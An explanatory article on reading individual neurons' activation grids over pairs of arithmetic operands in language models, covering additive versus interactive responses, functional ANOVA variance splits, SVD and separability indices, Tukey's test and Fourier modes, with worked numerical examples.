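# Additive and interactive neuron responses over grids of operand pairs

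## What does an operand grid show about a single neuron?

An operand grid is a table of one neuron's responses to every pair of values that two inputs, called operands, can take. Researchers use these grids to study how neural networks handle tasks such as addition, where a network must complete a prompt like "36 + 59 =". They run the network on every pair of numbers and record how strongly the neuron responds to each pair, with a row for each first number and a column for each second. They usually draw the table as a heatmap. From it, they can work out whether the neuron adds a response to the first operand to a response to the second, or responds to particular combinations of the two. This gives evidence about where the network combines the numbers.

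### What a neuron computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and keeps a long vector, x, for each token position. Attention heads copy information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately, and each MLP consists of thousands of neurons. "Unit" is the general term for any single-number response in a network, such as a neuron's output, and in a language model it nearly always means an MLP neuron.

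An ordinary neuron multiplies each entry of x by a learned weight and adds up the products, plus a constant c. The result is its pre-activation. A nonlinear function σ then turns the pre-activation into the activation, h:

h = σ(w · x + c)

A common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The MLP then adds h times the neuron's output vector to x, so the activation sets the size of the neuron's effect on everything downstream. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how four language models do arithmetic, reports that GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B have neurons of this kind.

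Most newer models use a gated neuron, which has two sets of input weights and multiplies the results:

h = Swish(v · x) × (u · x)

Here v holds the gate weights and u the "up" weights. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Shazeer (2020) proposed this version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. It changes the gate function of the gated linear unit that Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLP layers more efficient, describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

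A ReLU neuron's activation never falls below zero, so an empty-looking cell in its grid means that the neuron is off. A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this happens when the gate's weighted input is strongly positive and the up projection is strongly negative, and that the neuron then subtracts its output vector from x. A heatmap of a gated neuron therefore needs a colour scale that shows both signs. A gated neuron also has separate grids for the gate, the up projection and their product.

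### Recording a grid

To build the grid, one fixes a prompt template such as "a + b =", picks a layer and a token position, runs the model on every pair, and stores one number per neuron per pair. The model doesn't change between runs, and repeating a prompt gives the same number (up to rounding), so one run per pair is enough.

Researchers usually record the grid at the last token, the "=" sign. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so at the position of the first operand the network has no access to the second. A grid recorded there would show perfect horizontal stripes whatever the neuron did, simply because of word order. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could extract the correct answer with high accuracy only from the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, so they recorded their grids in the middle and late layers.

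A grid with 100 values for each operand requires 10,000 runs of the model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on all pairs from 1 to 100 in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), and Anthropic's researchers used pairs from 0 to 99 in a March 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The number of runs grows with the square of the range, so the operands from 0 to 300 that Nikankin and colleagues used make 90,601 pairs for each arithmetic operation. Each run yields the activations of every neuron in the model, so the same set of runs produces a grid for every neuron.

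Every operand pair also has to break into the same number of tokens. If a model uses one token for 7 but two for some larger number, the larger operand is split across two vectors and the "=" sign moves one position later. Even if the activation were always recorded at the "=", neighbouring cells could differ in prompt layout as well as in operand, and it would be unclear which difference changed the neuron's activation. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts of exactly four tokens (operand, operator, operand, equals sign) and dropped those whose answer was not a single token. For GPT-J and Pythia, where the single-token limit is 520, the answer rule removes a triangle from the corner of the addition grid where both operands are large. In subtraction, it removes every pair with a negative answer, which is roughly half the grid.

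### Reading the patterns

In a grid with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b, a neuron that depends only on a has the same value across each row, which produces horizontal stripes. Vertical stripes mean that only b matters. In one task from Feucht and colleagues, the model had to output the time a given number of hours after a starting hour. One neuron's gate was active when the starting hour was a multiple of five, which produced horizontal stripes. Its up projection responded when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 when divided by five, which produced vertical stripes.

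When stripes cross, both operands matter. If a crossing cell is as bright as its row stripe and column stripe added together, the neuron may be adding two separate responses. If only the crossings light up, the neuron requires both conditions at once. Anthropic researchers found responses of this second kind to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which make a regular lattice of spots ten rows and ten columns apart. Their plots show features of a transcoder, a substitute component trained to imitate the MLPs, rather than the model's own neurons. A heatmap can blur the distinction between the two kinds of response if its colour scale saturates, because a crossing twice as bright as its stripes then looks the same as they do.

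Diagonal bands indicate that a neuron responds to the sum or difference of the operands. If a increases downwards and b increases to the right, pairs with the same sum lie on lines from lower left to upper right, and pairs with the same difference on lines from upper left to lower right. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that is highly active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, which produces a single wide band. Parallel bands at intervals of ten would indicate that a neuron responds to the last digit of the answer. A single thin line where a equals b indicates that it responds to identical operands.

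A rectangular block means that the neuron responds when a lies in one range and b in another. An isolated cell means that it responds to a single combination, although one bright cell among ten thousand may also be an accident of that prompt. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the plain-language companion to the Feucht paper, has an interactive heatmap where readers can look up the pair behind a cell.

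Nikankin and colleagues sorted such pictures into five types: range, modulo (a fixed remainder), digit pattern, identical operands, and, for division only, a small set of favoured answers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same five types. The type does not always show whether a neuron responds to one operand or to a combination of the two, because a range, remainder or digit pattern can apply to either an operand or the result. The range 100 to 200, for example, appears as a stripe when it applies to an operand and as a diagonal band when it applies to the result.

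### The four-point contrast

The question behind all these patterns fits in a grid of two rows and two columns. Pick two values of a and two values of b, call them 0 and 1, and write y₁₀ for the response when a has its value 1 and b its value 0. Does changing b have the same effect at both values of a? At a = 1 the change is y₁₁ − y₁₀, and at a = 0 it is y₀₁ − y₀₀. Subtracting one from the other gives the four-point contrast:

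y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

| Response | y₀₀ | y₀₁ | y₁₀ | y₁₁ | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| On when both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| On when at least one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| On when exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the response has the additive form f(a) + g(b), each f and each g term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the contrast is zero. Conversely, if the contrast is zero for every choice of two rows and two columns, the response is additive, because for any fixed reference row a₀ and column b₀, y(a, b) = y(a, b₀) + y(a₀, b) − y(a₀, b₀), which is a function of a plus a function of b. One row and one column, 199 numbers, therefore determine an additive 100 by 100 grid. In a non-additive grid, any of the other 9,801 cells can differ from the values these predict.

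A neuron that responds only along a thin diagonal band is not additive. For example, a neuron that is on only when the sum is 9 is off for 3 + 5 and 4 + 6 and on for 3 + 6 and 4 + 5, which gives 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, as in the last line of the table. Diagonal contours alone don't show that a neuron is non-additive, because a neuron whose activation rises linearly with a + b also has them and is additive.

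Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, apply the same contrast to whole networks and average its absolute value over many sampled inputs. One of their tests uses a known formula in which only two of ten inputs interact. In a standard MLP trained on it, that pair accounted for only 31.0% of the total interaction strength, and the rest came from pairs that the formula treats additively. Trained networks apparently contain a good deal of interaction that their task doesn't require, so a nonzero contrast is not very informative by itself. The full variance split is needed to measure how much of a neuron's variation the interaction accounts for.

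The contrast also depends on whether it is taken before or after the nonlinearity. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found attention heads that each copy a single operand to the final position. If nothing else has mixed the operands, the vector there is the sum of a contribution from a and a contribution from b. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of that vector's entries, so it is also additive and its contrast is zero. The activation can still have a nonzero contrast. For example, let a and b be 0 or 1 and let the pre-activation be a + b − 1. Its four values are −1, 0, 0 and 1, which have a contrast of zero. ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 1, which have a contrast of 1, so the neuron appears to detect a combination of operands even though it only applies a threshold to a sum.

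A threshold on an additive pre-activation is limited by what the Transformer Circuits Thread article calls the parallelogram constraint. If the pre-activation is additive, its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive. A neuron that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for a pair that doesn't sum to 5, so a single threshold can't produce a neuron that is active exactly when the sum is 5 directly from the operands. This argument is exact only if the pre-activation is additive. Earlier MLPs may already have mixed the operands, and the model also rescales x before the MLP receives it, by an amount that can depend on both operands.

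The constraint doesn't apply to gated neurons, because multiplication creates interaction without any threshold. Suppose the gate depends only on a and the up projection only on b. The activation is then a function of a times a function of b, and its contrast equals the change in the gate's output multiplied by the change in the up projection. The contrast is zero only if at least one of these changes is zero.

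### Two meanings of "separable"

Some writers use "separable" for a sum of per-operand functions, f(a) + g(b), but neuroscientists usually mean a product, f(a) × g(b). A grid rarely fits both definitions unless one operand has no effect. For example, the grid with rows 1, 2 and 3, 6 is a perfect product, since the second row is three times the first, but its four-point contrast is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so it is not a sum. Researchers who agree on every value in this grid could therefore call the neuron either separable or interactive, depending on which definition they use.

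Here, "separable" on its own means additive, and a response of the form f(a) × g(b) is "product-separable". The logarithm of a strictly positive product-separable response is additive, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. For example, the logs of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a contrast of exactly zero. Li and colleagues use this identity to compute the products in their networks. It is of little use for neurons in language models, because ReLU activations are often zero and gated activations are often negative, and neither zero nor a negative number has a real logarithm.

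## How is a grid split into per-operand parts and an interaction?

The four-point contrast compares two rows and two columns at a time, and a 100 by 100 grid offers about 24.5 million ways to choose them. The two-way functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, covers the whole grid in one calculation. It writes each response as a sum of four terms:

y(a, b) = m + f(a) + g(b) + h(a, b)

Here m is the mean of all the cells. The main effect f(a) is the mean of row a minus m, and the main effect g(b) is the mean of column b minus m. The interaction term h(a, b) is what remains:

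h(a, b) = y(a, b) − (mean of row a) − (mean of column b) + m

These averages give every pair the same weight, as if someone drew the two operands uniformly and independently of each other.

The signs in the formula for h match those in the four-point contrast. Averaging the contrast for a cell (a, b) over all rows a′ and all columns b′ gives h(a, b), so h is zero in every cell if and only if the response is additive.

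### Why the variances add up

Two terms are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the grid. The proof that f, g and h are orthogonal uses the fact that each of them averages to zero. The main effect f consists of row means minus their overall average, so it averages to zero over a, and g averages to zero over b for the same reason. The interaction term h averages to zero along every row, because the mean of row a is m + f(a) by definition, and m + f(a) + g(b) already has that mean along the row. The same argument works for every column.

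The three products then follow:

- The average of f(a) × g(b) over the full grid is the average of f times the average of g, which is zero.
- Along any row, f(a) is constant and h averages to zero, so f(a) × h(a, b) averages to zero in each row and therefore over the grid.
- Along any column, g(b) is constant and h averages to zero, so g(b) × h(a, b) also averages to zero.

Squaring y − m = f + g + h gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms vanish on averaging, so

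Var(y) = Var(f) + Var(g) + Var(h)

where each variance is an average over all the cells. The interaction share is Var(h) / Var(y), the fraction of the unit's variance that lies in the interaction term. It runs from 0 for an additive unit to 1 for a unit whose rows all have the same mean and whose columns do too. A unit that never changes has no variance and therefore no interaction share. A unit that hardly changes can have a high share of very little, so the total variance belongs next to the share in any report of it.

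The zero averages also make the split unique. Without them, one could add 5 to every value of f, subtract 5 from every value of g, and get the same responses. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for inputs that take a finite number of values. The terms are unique and mutually orthogonal if the inputs are independent, but dependent inputs require a generalised version of the split.

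Because h is orthogonal to every function of a alone and every function of b alone, m + f(a) + g(b) is the best additive model of the grid in mean squared error. Its R², the proportion of variance it explains, is therefore one minus the interaction share. For a 100 by 100 grid, the model can be computed from 100 row means and 100 column means, without a fitting procedure.

### Where the split comes from

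Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper in which R. A. Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie divided the variance of a quantity over a finite grid of conditions. He credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending it in 1948 to functions of continuous inputs. Ilya Sobol' reached the same terms in 1969 by writing a function as a sum of fixed basis functions and grouping them by the inputs they involve.

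The usual citation for the decomposition is Hoeffding (1948), *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. That paper studies the variance, among other things, of U-statistics, which average a function over all the ways of choosing a few observations from a sample. However, *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (Nicholas Fisher and van Zwet, 2008) places the decomposition of an arbitrary function in an important unpublished paper that Hoeffding wrote in 1961. The question of credit has no practical consequence for operand grids, since they are finite and the 1923 setting already covers them.

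Researchers also apply the split to the output of whole networks. For example, *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) divides a network's prediction into one function per input feature and an interaction residual. On an operand grid, the split applies to the response of a single unit inside the network.

### A three-by-three example

Suppose a unit's response is y = 2 + a(1 + b), where a and b can each be 0, 1 or 2. Expanding the formula gives y = 2 + a + ab, which contains the product ab.

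| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Row mean | f(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| a = 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Column mean | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | |
| g(b) | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |

The overall mean is 4. Adding the main effects to it gives the additive part of each cell, and subtracting the additive part from the response gives the interaction term:

| | Additive part at b = 0, 1, 2 | Interaction term at b = 0, 1, 2 |
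|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| a = 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| a = 2 | 5, 6, 7 | −1, 0, 1 |

Every row and every column of the interaction term sums to zero, as the proof requires. The squared values of f are 4, 0 and 4, and each applies to three cells, so f contributes 24 to the total sum of squares. Likewise, g contributes 6. The interaction term has four cells with a square of 1, so it contributes 4. The total is 34, which matches the sum of the nine squared deviations from the mean. Dividing by the total gives shares of 70.6% for a, 17.6% for b and 11.8% for the interaction.

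In the first row, the response is 2 whatever the value of b, yet the additive part rises from 1 to 3 because the main effect of b is an average over rows. Each step in b raises the response by 0 in the first row, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, so the average of 1 is correct only for the second. The additive model still accounts for 88% of the variance, although it is wrong about the effect of b in two of the three rows.

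The reason is that most of a product's variance can end up in the main effects. Both operands average 1 here, and

ab = 1 + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + (a − 1)(b − 1)

Only the last piece goes into the interaction term. A unit that computed only ab would have an interaction share of 25% on this grid. If the operands took the values −1, 0 and 1 instead, the same product would have a share of 100%.

For any product-separable response p(a) × q(b) in which both factors vary, the interaction share is

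1 / (1 + mean(p)² / Var(p) + mean(q)² / Var(q))

so it is small if either factor has a mean that is large compared with its spread. A gated neuron whose gate depends only on a and whose up projection depends only on b has exactly this form. If the gate's output and the up projection both had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the neuron would be a perfect multiplier with an interaction share of 1/201, or 0.5%. A high additive fit therefore does not show that a unit lacks a product.

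A larger interaction share also doesn't show that a neuron multiplies its operands. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) only adds and applies a threshold. When a and b are each 0 or 1, its responses are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and its interaction share is one third, nearly three times the share in the three-by-three example.

The main effect also understates how much an operand matters, because it leaves out interactions. For a single input, Owen's lower Sobol' index is the variance of the main effect, and the upper index adds the variance of every interaction that involves the input. For b in the example, the lower index is 17.6% of the variance and the upper index is 29.4%. The upper indices of a and b sum to 111.8% because both include the interaction. A claim that a unit "mostly ignores" an operand needs a small upper index, since a unit with a lower index of zero for b can still change its response with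 b at every value of a.

### Replicates instead of significance tests

Gelman (2006), in *Analysis of variance*, describes ANOVA as usually combining a decomposition of sums of squares with a test (the F-test) of the hypothesis that a given source of variation is zero. An operand grid needs only the decomposition. In an ordinary experiment, the F-test compares the variation from one source with measurement noise, which a trained network doesn't have. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, note that many computer models also lack this noise.

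A full grid also has no sampling error, because it contains every pair in the range. If h differs from zero by more than rounding error, the unit has an interaction on that grid, and the remaining question is how large it is.

Running the test anyway can mislead. With only one measurement per cell, noise can't be estimated from repeats, so the textbook two-way test uses the interaction term as its noise estimate, even though the interaction is what the researcher wants to measure. On the three-by-three grid, the numbers are exact and b changes the response in two of the three rows. Yet the test gives b an F value of 3 and a p-value of 0.16, which most readers would take to mean that the data show no reliable effect of b.

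It is still uncertain whether the unit would behave the same way in a slightly different prompt. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* by varying the wording. Their main prompts describe an event that runs between two months, and they change the name of the person addressed, the word for the event and the day of the month, none of which affects the answer. They call each combination of these details a replicate and draw ten at random. As with the operands, all replicates must have the same number of tokens. They split the activations separately for each replicate, plot the range covering the central 80% of the ten results, and use no significance tests.

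Wording clearly makes some difference. Llama-3.1-8B's first-choice accuracy on these prompts was 62.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across replicates. A single wording could therefore give an unrepresentative grid.

The split should come before the averaging, because averaging first can hide an interaction. Suppose a unit's interaction term has one sign in half of the wordings and the opposite sign in the other half. Each grid then has a substantial interaction share, but the average of the grids has none. Splitting each grid first and comparing the shares avoids this, and comparing the interaction terms cell by cell would also reveal the change of sign.

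A narrow range across replicates supports a result only for the kind of variation the replicates contain. Ten versions of one sentence with different names and dates are evidence about that sentence, but much weaker evidence about a bare "a + b =" or a word problem.

### Vectors and three operands

The same formulas work if y(a, b) is a vector of activations, such as all the neurons in an MLP layer or the vector x at the final token. The averages apply to each coordinate separately, and squared lengths replace squares. Arora and colleagues use the term "energy fraction" for the mean squared length of the interaction vector divided by the mean squared length of the activation vector after its overall mean is subtracted. They use a ratio because activations grow substantially from layer to layer, mostly through growth in the mean, which makes raw lengths hard to compare.

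The interaction share of a vector is the average of its coordinates' shares, weighted by their variances. A few units with large variances can therefore dominate it. If one unit has a variance of 99 and no interaction, and another has a variance of 1 that is entirely interaction, the pair has a share of 1%. Researchers interested in individual neurons need the individual shares. For the vector that layers pass to each other, the combined share is useful because it stays the same when the coordinate axes are rotated, while the shares of single coordinates generally change.

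With three operands there are eight terms: the overall mean, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The pairwise interaction of a and b comes from averaging the responses over c and splitting the resulting two-way grid as before. The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting the other seven terms. Arora and colleagues prove in their appendix that any two different terms are orthogonal, because at least one operand appears in only one of them and averaging their product over that operand first gives zero. Owen gives the general count of variance components as 2^d − 1 for d operands, which is 3 for two operands, 7 for three and 15 for four.

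A pairwise interaction averages over the third operand, so it can miss a dependence between two operands that changes with the third. In the months task, the model has to find the month that is as far from C as B is from A, so the answer is C + B − A, counted around a cycle of twelve. A unit that depends only on this answer has only a three-way interaction. If two of the months are fixed and the third runs through the year, the answer takes each of its twelve values once. The unit's average response is therefore always the same, and all single-operand and pairwise terms are zero. For the same reason, a sum-tuned unit that depends only on a + b modulo n has an interaction share of 100% on a grid that covers one full cycle of each operand.

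A full grid with n values for each of d operands takes n^d runs. Twelve months in three positions make 1,728 prompts, or 17,280 with ten replicates, which is still manageable. Three operands from 0 to 99 would make a million prompts per wording. Arora and colleagues list this exponential growth as a limitation of the method.

The variance of the interaction, Var(h), can instead be estimated by sampling. For two operands, one can draw two values of a and two values of b at random, compute the four-point contrast, and repeat. The average of the squared contrast is four times Var(h), because the additive parts cancel and the four interaction terms are uncorrelated. In the three-by-three example the average is 16/9, and a quarter of that is 4/9, which matches the interaction sum of squares, 4, divided by the nine cells. Owen says that a direct estimate for an interaction among k inputs takes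 2^k runs per draw, so a pair takes four runs and a triple takes eight.

A sampled estimate does have a margin of error, so statistical inference applies again. *Computer Experiments*, an overview of the statistical study of deterministic programs, notes that confidence intervals require randomness and that choosing input points at random can supply it. The interval then describes how far the sample might differ from the full grid, not noise in the network.

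### Amount without shape

The interaction share measures how much of the variance is interaction, but not what pattern the interaction forms. Reordering the rows or columns of a grid leaves all three shares unchanged, because means do not depend on order. Shuffling could turn a heatmap's diagonal bands into scattered dots without changing the shares. This is convenient when the operands are months or words with no natural numerical scale, but it means the shares leave out most of what a reader sees in the heatmap.

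The interaction term h can be nonzero where a unit is off, so its individual values don't show which combinations the unit detects. For a unit that outputs 1 when both operands are 1 and 0 otherwise, h is ¼ in the cell where both are 1, ¼ in the cell where both are 0, and −¼ in the other two. Subtracting the main effects spreads the response in one cell across all four.

Units that respond to different conditions can therefore have identical shares. On a three-by-three grid with operands 0, 1 and 2, one unit might be on only when the operands are equal, and another only when their sum is a multiple of three. Each unit is on in exactly one cell of every row and column, so neither has main effects and both have an interaction share of 100%.

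## What do low-rank and Fourier decompositions add?

Two further decompositions describe the interaction's pattern, which the interaction share leaves out. The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses a grid as a sum of products, and the Fourier transform expresses it as a sum of waves.

### Grids as sums of products

The SVD of a grid has the form

y(a, b) = σ₁u₁(a)v₁(b) + σ₂u₂(a)v₂(b) + …

Each u depends only on the first operand and each v only on the second. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are positive and set the size of each product, from largest to smallest. The first product is the best fit to the grid in squared error, the next is the best fit to what the first leaves over, and so on until nothing is left. The squared values of each u sum to 1 and different u's are orthogonal, and the same holds for the v's, so the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared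 responses over all the cells.

The number of products is the rank of the grid. A 100 by 100 grid can have any rank up to 100.

A product-separable response p(a) × q(b) is already a single product, so its grid has rank 1. An additive response f(a) + g(b) is the sum of f(a) × 1 and 1 × g(b), so its rank is at most 2. As with the product ab earlier, the interaction in p(a) × q(b) is the product of the two factors' deviations from their means:

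h(a, b) = (p(a) − mean(p)) × (q(b) − mean(q))

This is again one product, so it has rank 1 if both factors vary.

### The separability index and how it misleads

Neuroscientists often measure how close a grid is to a single product with the separability index, which divides the largest squared singular value by the sum of all of them:

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The index is 1 for a perfect product. Its minimum for a four-by-four table is 0.25, because the largest of four squared singular values is at least a quarter of their sum. Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, applied it to tables of this size but described it as near 0 for a fully inseparable one. Other researchers report its complement, an inseparability index. In a study of hearing by van der Willigen, Versnel and van Opstal (2023), *Spectral-temporal processing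 of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans*, that index is 0 when a single product is enough.

An additive grid can also come very close to a product. The additive part of the earlier three-by-three example has the rows 1, 2, 3 / 3, 4, 5 / 5, 6, 7 and an interaction share of zero. Its squared responses sum to 174, and its two squared singular values are about 173.17 and 0.83, so its separability index is 0.995. The full grid in that example, 2 + a + ab, has an interaction share of 11.8%, and its index is also 0.995. Both grids are nearly perfect products by this index, so it does not distinguish between them.

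Most of this comes from the mean, because the SVD is applied to the raw responses without subtracting their mean, and a constant grid is a perfect product. In the additive grid, the mean of 4 accounts for 144 of the 174. Subtracting it lowers the index to 0.8, while adding 100 to every cell of the original grid would bring the index even closer to 1. Neither step changes how the unit's response varies with its operands. A grid of random numbers whose mean is ten times their standard deviation has an index of about 0.99.

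Kanth and Ray (2024), in *Gamma Responses to Colored Natural Stimuli Can Be Predicted from Local Low-Level Stimulus Features*, measured a brain rhythm in monkeys while varying two features of an image. They obtained average indices between 0.94 and 0.99 and compared each index with those of random matrices that had the same mean and variance. This comparison rules out noise around a high baseline but not a sum, because an additive grid also has far more structure than noise.

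They also directly compared a product model with a sum model, both using the grid's row and column sums (the marginals). To give each model two coefficients, they included an intercept only in the product model. This puts the sum at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison needs an intercept in both. An additive response equals its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean, and the sum model can't subtract that constant without an intercept. On the additive grid above, the product model leaves a squared error of about 1.0 and the sum model leaves 4.6, so the product model fits better even though the grid is additive.

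### Centring first

The remedy is to subtract the overall mean and both main effects before applying the SVD, so that only the interaction term is decomposed. For the additive grid, this term is zero. For the grid 2 + a + ab, it is (a − 1)(b − 1), a single product whose squared singular value, 4, equals the whole interaction sum of squares.

Mandel (1971), in *A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data*, proposed this model for two-way tables in general:

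y(a, b) = m + f(a) + g(b) + σ₁u₁(a)v₁(b) + σ₂u₂(a)v₂(b) + …

The squared singular values add up to the interaction sum of squares, so each one gives its product's share of the interaction. Because every row and column of the interaction sums to zero, a 100 by 100 grid needs at most 99 products. Mandel thought the main advantage was that every function in the model still depends on only one variable, as in an additive model.

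Mandel's main example is the density of mixtures of alcohol and water at six concentrations and seven temperatures. One product accounts for more than 99.9% of the interaction, and its temperature factor is almost exactly the main effect of temperature with the sign reversed. The interaction therefore amounts to the concentration changing the size of the temperature effect. The next product accounts for only about one part in 8,000 of the interaction, but he kept it because it was well above the measurement error.

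Plant breeders use the same model, which they call AMMI ("additive main effects and multiplicative interaction"), to study how crop varieties perform in different environments. *Genetic Interaction Studies Reveal Superior Performance of Rhizobium tropici CIAT899* applies it to combinations of bean varieties and soil bacteria, and notes that researchers typically keep two products.

### Tukey's single number

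An older approach allows the interaction only one free number. The statistician John Tukey published a test in 1949 that in effect fits

h(a, b) = k × f(a) × g(b)

The interaction has to equal k times the product of the two main effects, so k is the only quantity left to estimate. Statisticians therefore call this a one-degree-of-freedom test. The remaining degrees of freedom can be used to estimate noise, even with one measurement per cell.

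An operand grid doesn't need the significance test, but k itself is useful. If the interaction has Tukey's form and k isn't zero, the response can be rearranged as

y(a, b) = (m − 1/k) + k × (f(a) + 1/k) × (g(b) + 1/k)

which is a constant plus one product. In the example, m is 4 and k is ½, and the right-hand side becomes 2 + a(1 + b), the formula that generated the grid. The constant vanishes when k = 1/m, and only then is the response a pure product. Mandel used this reasoning on a table of spectrophotometer readings. A single product was enough, its factors matched the main effects, and the constant was smaller than the measurement error, so the readings were products for practical purposes.

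In *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test*, Šimeček and Šimečková (2012) simulated how well Tukey's test detects interactions that aren't a product of the main effects. They generated 10,000 noisy tables for each setting, with ten rows and either 10 or 50 columns. The test worked well when the interaction was a product of the main effects. When the interaction's column factor was unrelated to the column effects, the test missed even large interactions in tables with 50 columns. Refitting the main effects together with the product term recovered much of the lost power.

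Tests based on the singular values of the centred table did detect these interactions. Johnson and Graybill's 1972 test divides the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. This ratio is the separability index of the centred table, and it measures how much of the interaction can be written as a single product of a row factor and a column factor.

Tukey's form doesn't work for a unit without main effects, because the estimate of k divides by the sums of squares of f and g, which are then zero. Many sum-tuned units have no main effects, and waves describe them better.

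### Fourier modes of a grid

Some operands are cyclic. January follows December, and in arithmetic modulo n the value after n − 1 is 0. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform writes an n by n grid over such operands as a sum of modes, one for each pair of frequencies k and l:

y(a, b) = Σ c(k, l) × e^(2πi(ka + lb)/n)

The frequency k is the number of cycles the wave completes as a runs once through its n values, and l is the same for b. The coefficient c(k, l) sets the size and phase of the mode. The complex numbers are only a convenience, because in a grid of real numbers the modes (k, l) and (−k, −l) combine into a single cosine wave.

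Every mode belongs to exactly one term of the variance split:

- The mode (0, 0) is the overall mean.
- Modes (k, 0) with k ≠ 0 vary only with a and make up its main effect. Modes (0, l) with l ≠ 0 do the same for b.
- Modes in which neither frequency is zero average to zero along every row and every column, so they make up the interaction.

A mode (k, l) is part of a main effect if exactly one of k and l is zero, and part of the interaction if neither is. Because the modes are orthogonal, the interaction share is the sum of |c(k, l)|² over the interaction modes, divided by the same sum over all modes except (0, 0).

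When k = l, the wave depends only on the sum a + b, because ka + lb = k(a + b). A response that depends only on a + b modulo n consists entirely of such modes. Similarly, modes with k = −l depend only on a − b. If n is even, the mode with k = l = n/2 belongs to both groups, because a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even.

Arora and colleagues measure this with the mode fraction. For two months A and B, it is the share of the interaction's squared size that lies on the modes for B − A. A twelve-month cycle has 121 interaction modes, 11 of which depend only on the difference, so an interaction with no structure has an expected mode fraction of 11/121, or about 0.09. Even a negligible interaction can have a mode fraction of 1, so they also report the energy fraction.

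The transform also provides compact labels. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, apply it to activations in a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113, over all 12,769 pairs. They might label a response as 70% cos(7x + 7y) and 30% cos(31x + 31y), where the percentages are shares of its variance. Usually only the sum wave or only the difference wave is present at a given frequency. Sometimes both appear with nearly equal size, and the researchers then switch to a product, using the identity

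½cos(x + y) + ½cos(x − y) = cos(x)cos(y)

A response that is a single product in the SVD can therefore take two waves to describe.

### A worked example: one wave in the sum

A response that is entirely interaction can also be a single Fourier wave. Suppose a unit's response is cos(2π(a + b)/10) on a ten-by-ten grid, with both operands running from 0 to 9. The grid covers one full cycle of each operand, so the unit, like any sum-tuned unit on such a grid, has no main effects and an interaction share of 1. Its Fourier transform has one wave, with k = l = 1.

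To find the singular values, write α for 2πa/10 and β for 2πb/10. Then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which is a sum of two products. Over the ten values of an operand, the squared cosines sum to 5, the squared sines also sum to 5, and the cosine and sine are orthogonal. Each product therefore has a singular value of √5 × √5 = 5. The squares, 25 and 25, add up to 50, which matches 100 cells with an average square of ½. The rank is 2 and the separability index is 0.5.

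Because the singular values are equal, the individual factors are arbitrary. Adding any fixed angle to α and subtracting it from β leaves α + β unchanged, so the identity still holds but gives a different pair of products. SVD software returns one of infinitely many such pairs, so the operand value at which u₁ peaks is not meaningful.

Two small changes to the unit show how unstable the index and the rank can be:

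| Response | Interaction share | Separability index | Rank | Rank after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(a + b)/10) | 100% | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| The same plus 5 | 100% | 0.98 | 3 | 2 |
| The same after ReLU | 100% | 0.42 | 7 | 6 |

Adding 5 gives the unit an index like that of a nearly perfect product, although all of the unit's variation is interaction. Centring fixes this because subtracting the mean also removes the constant.

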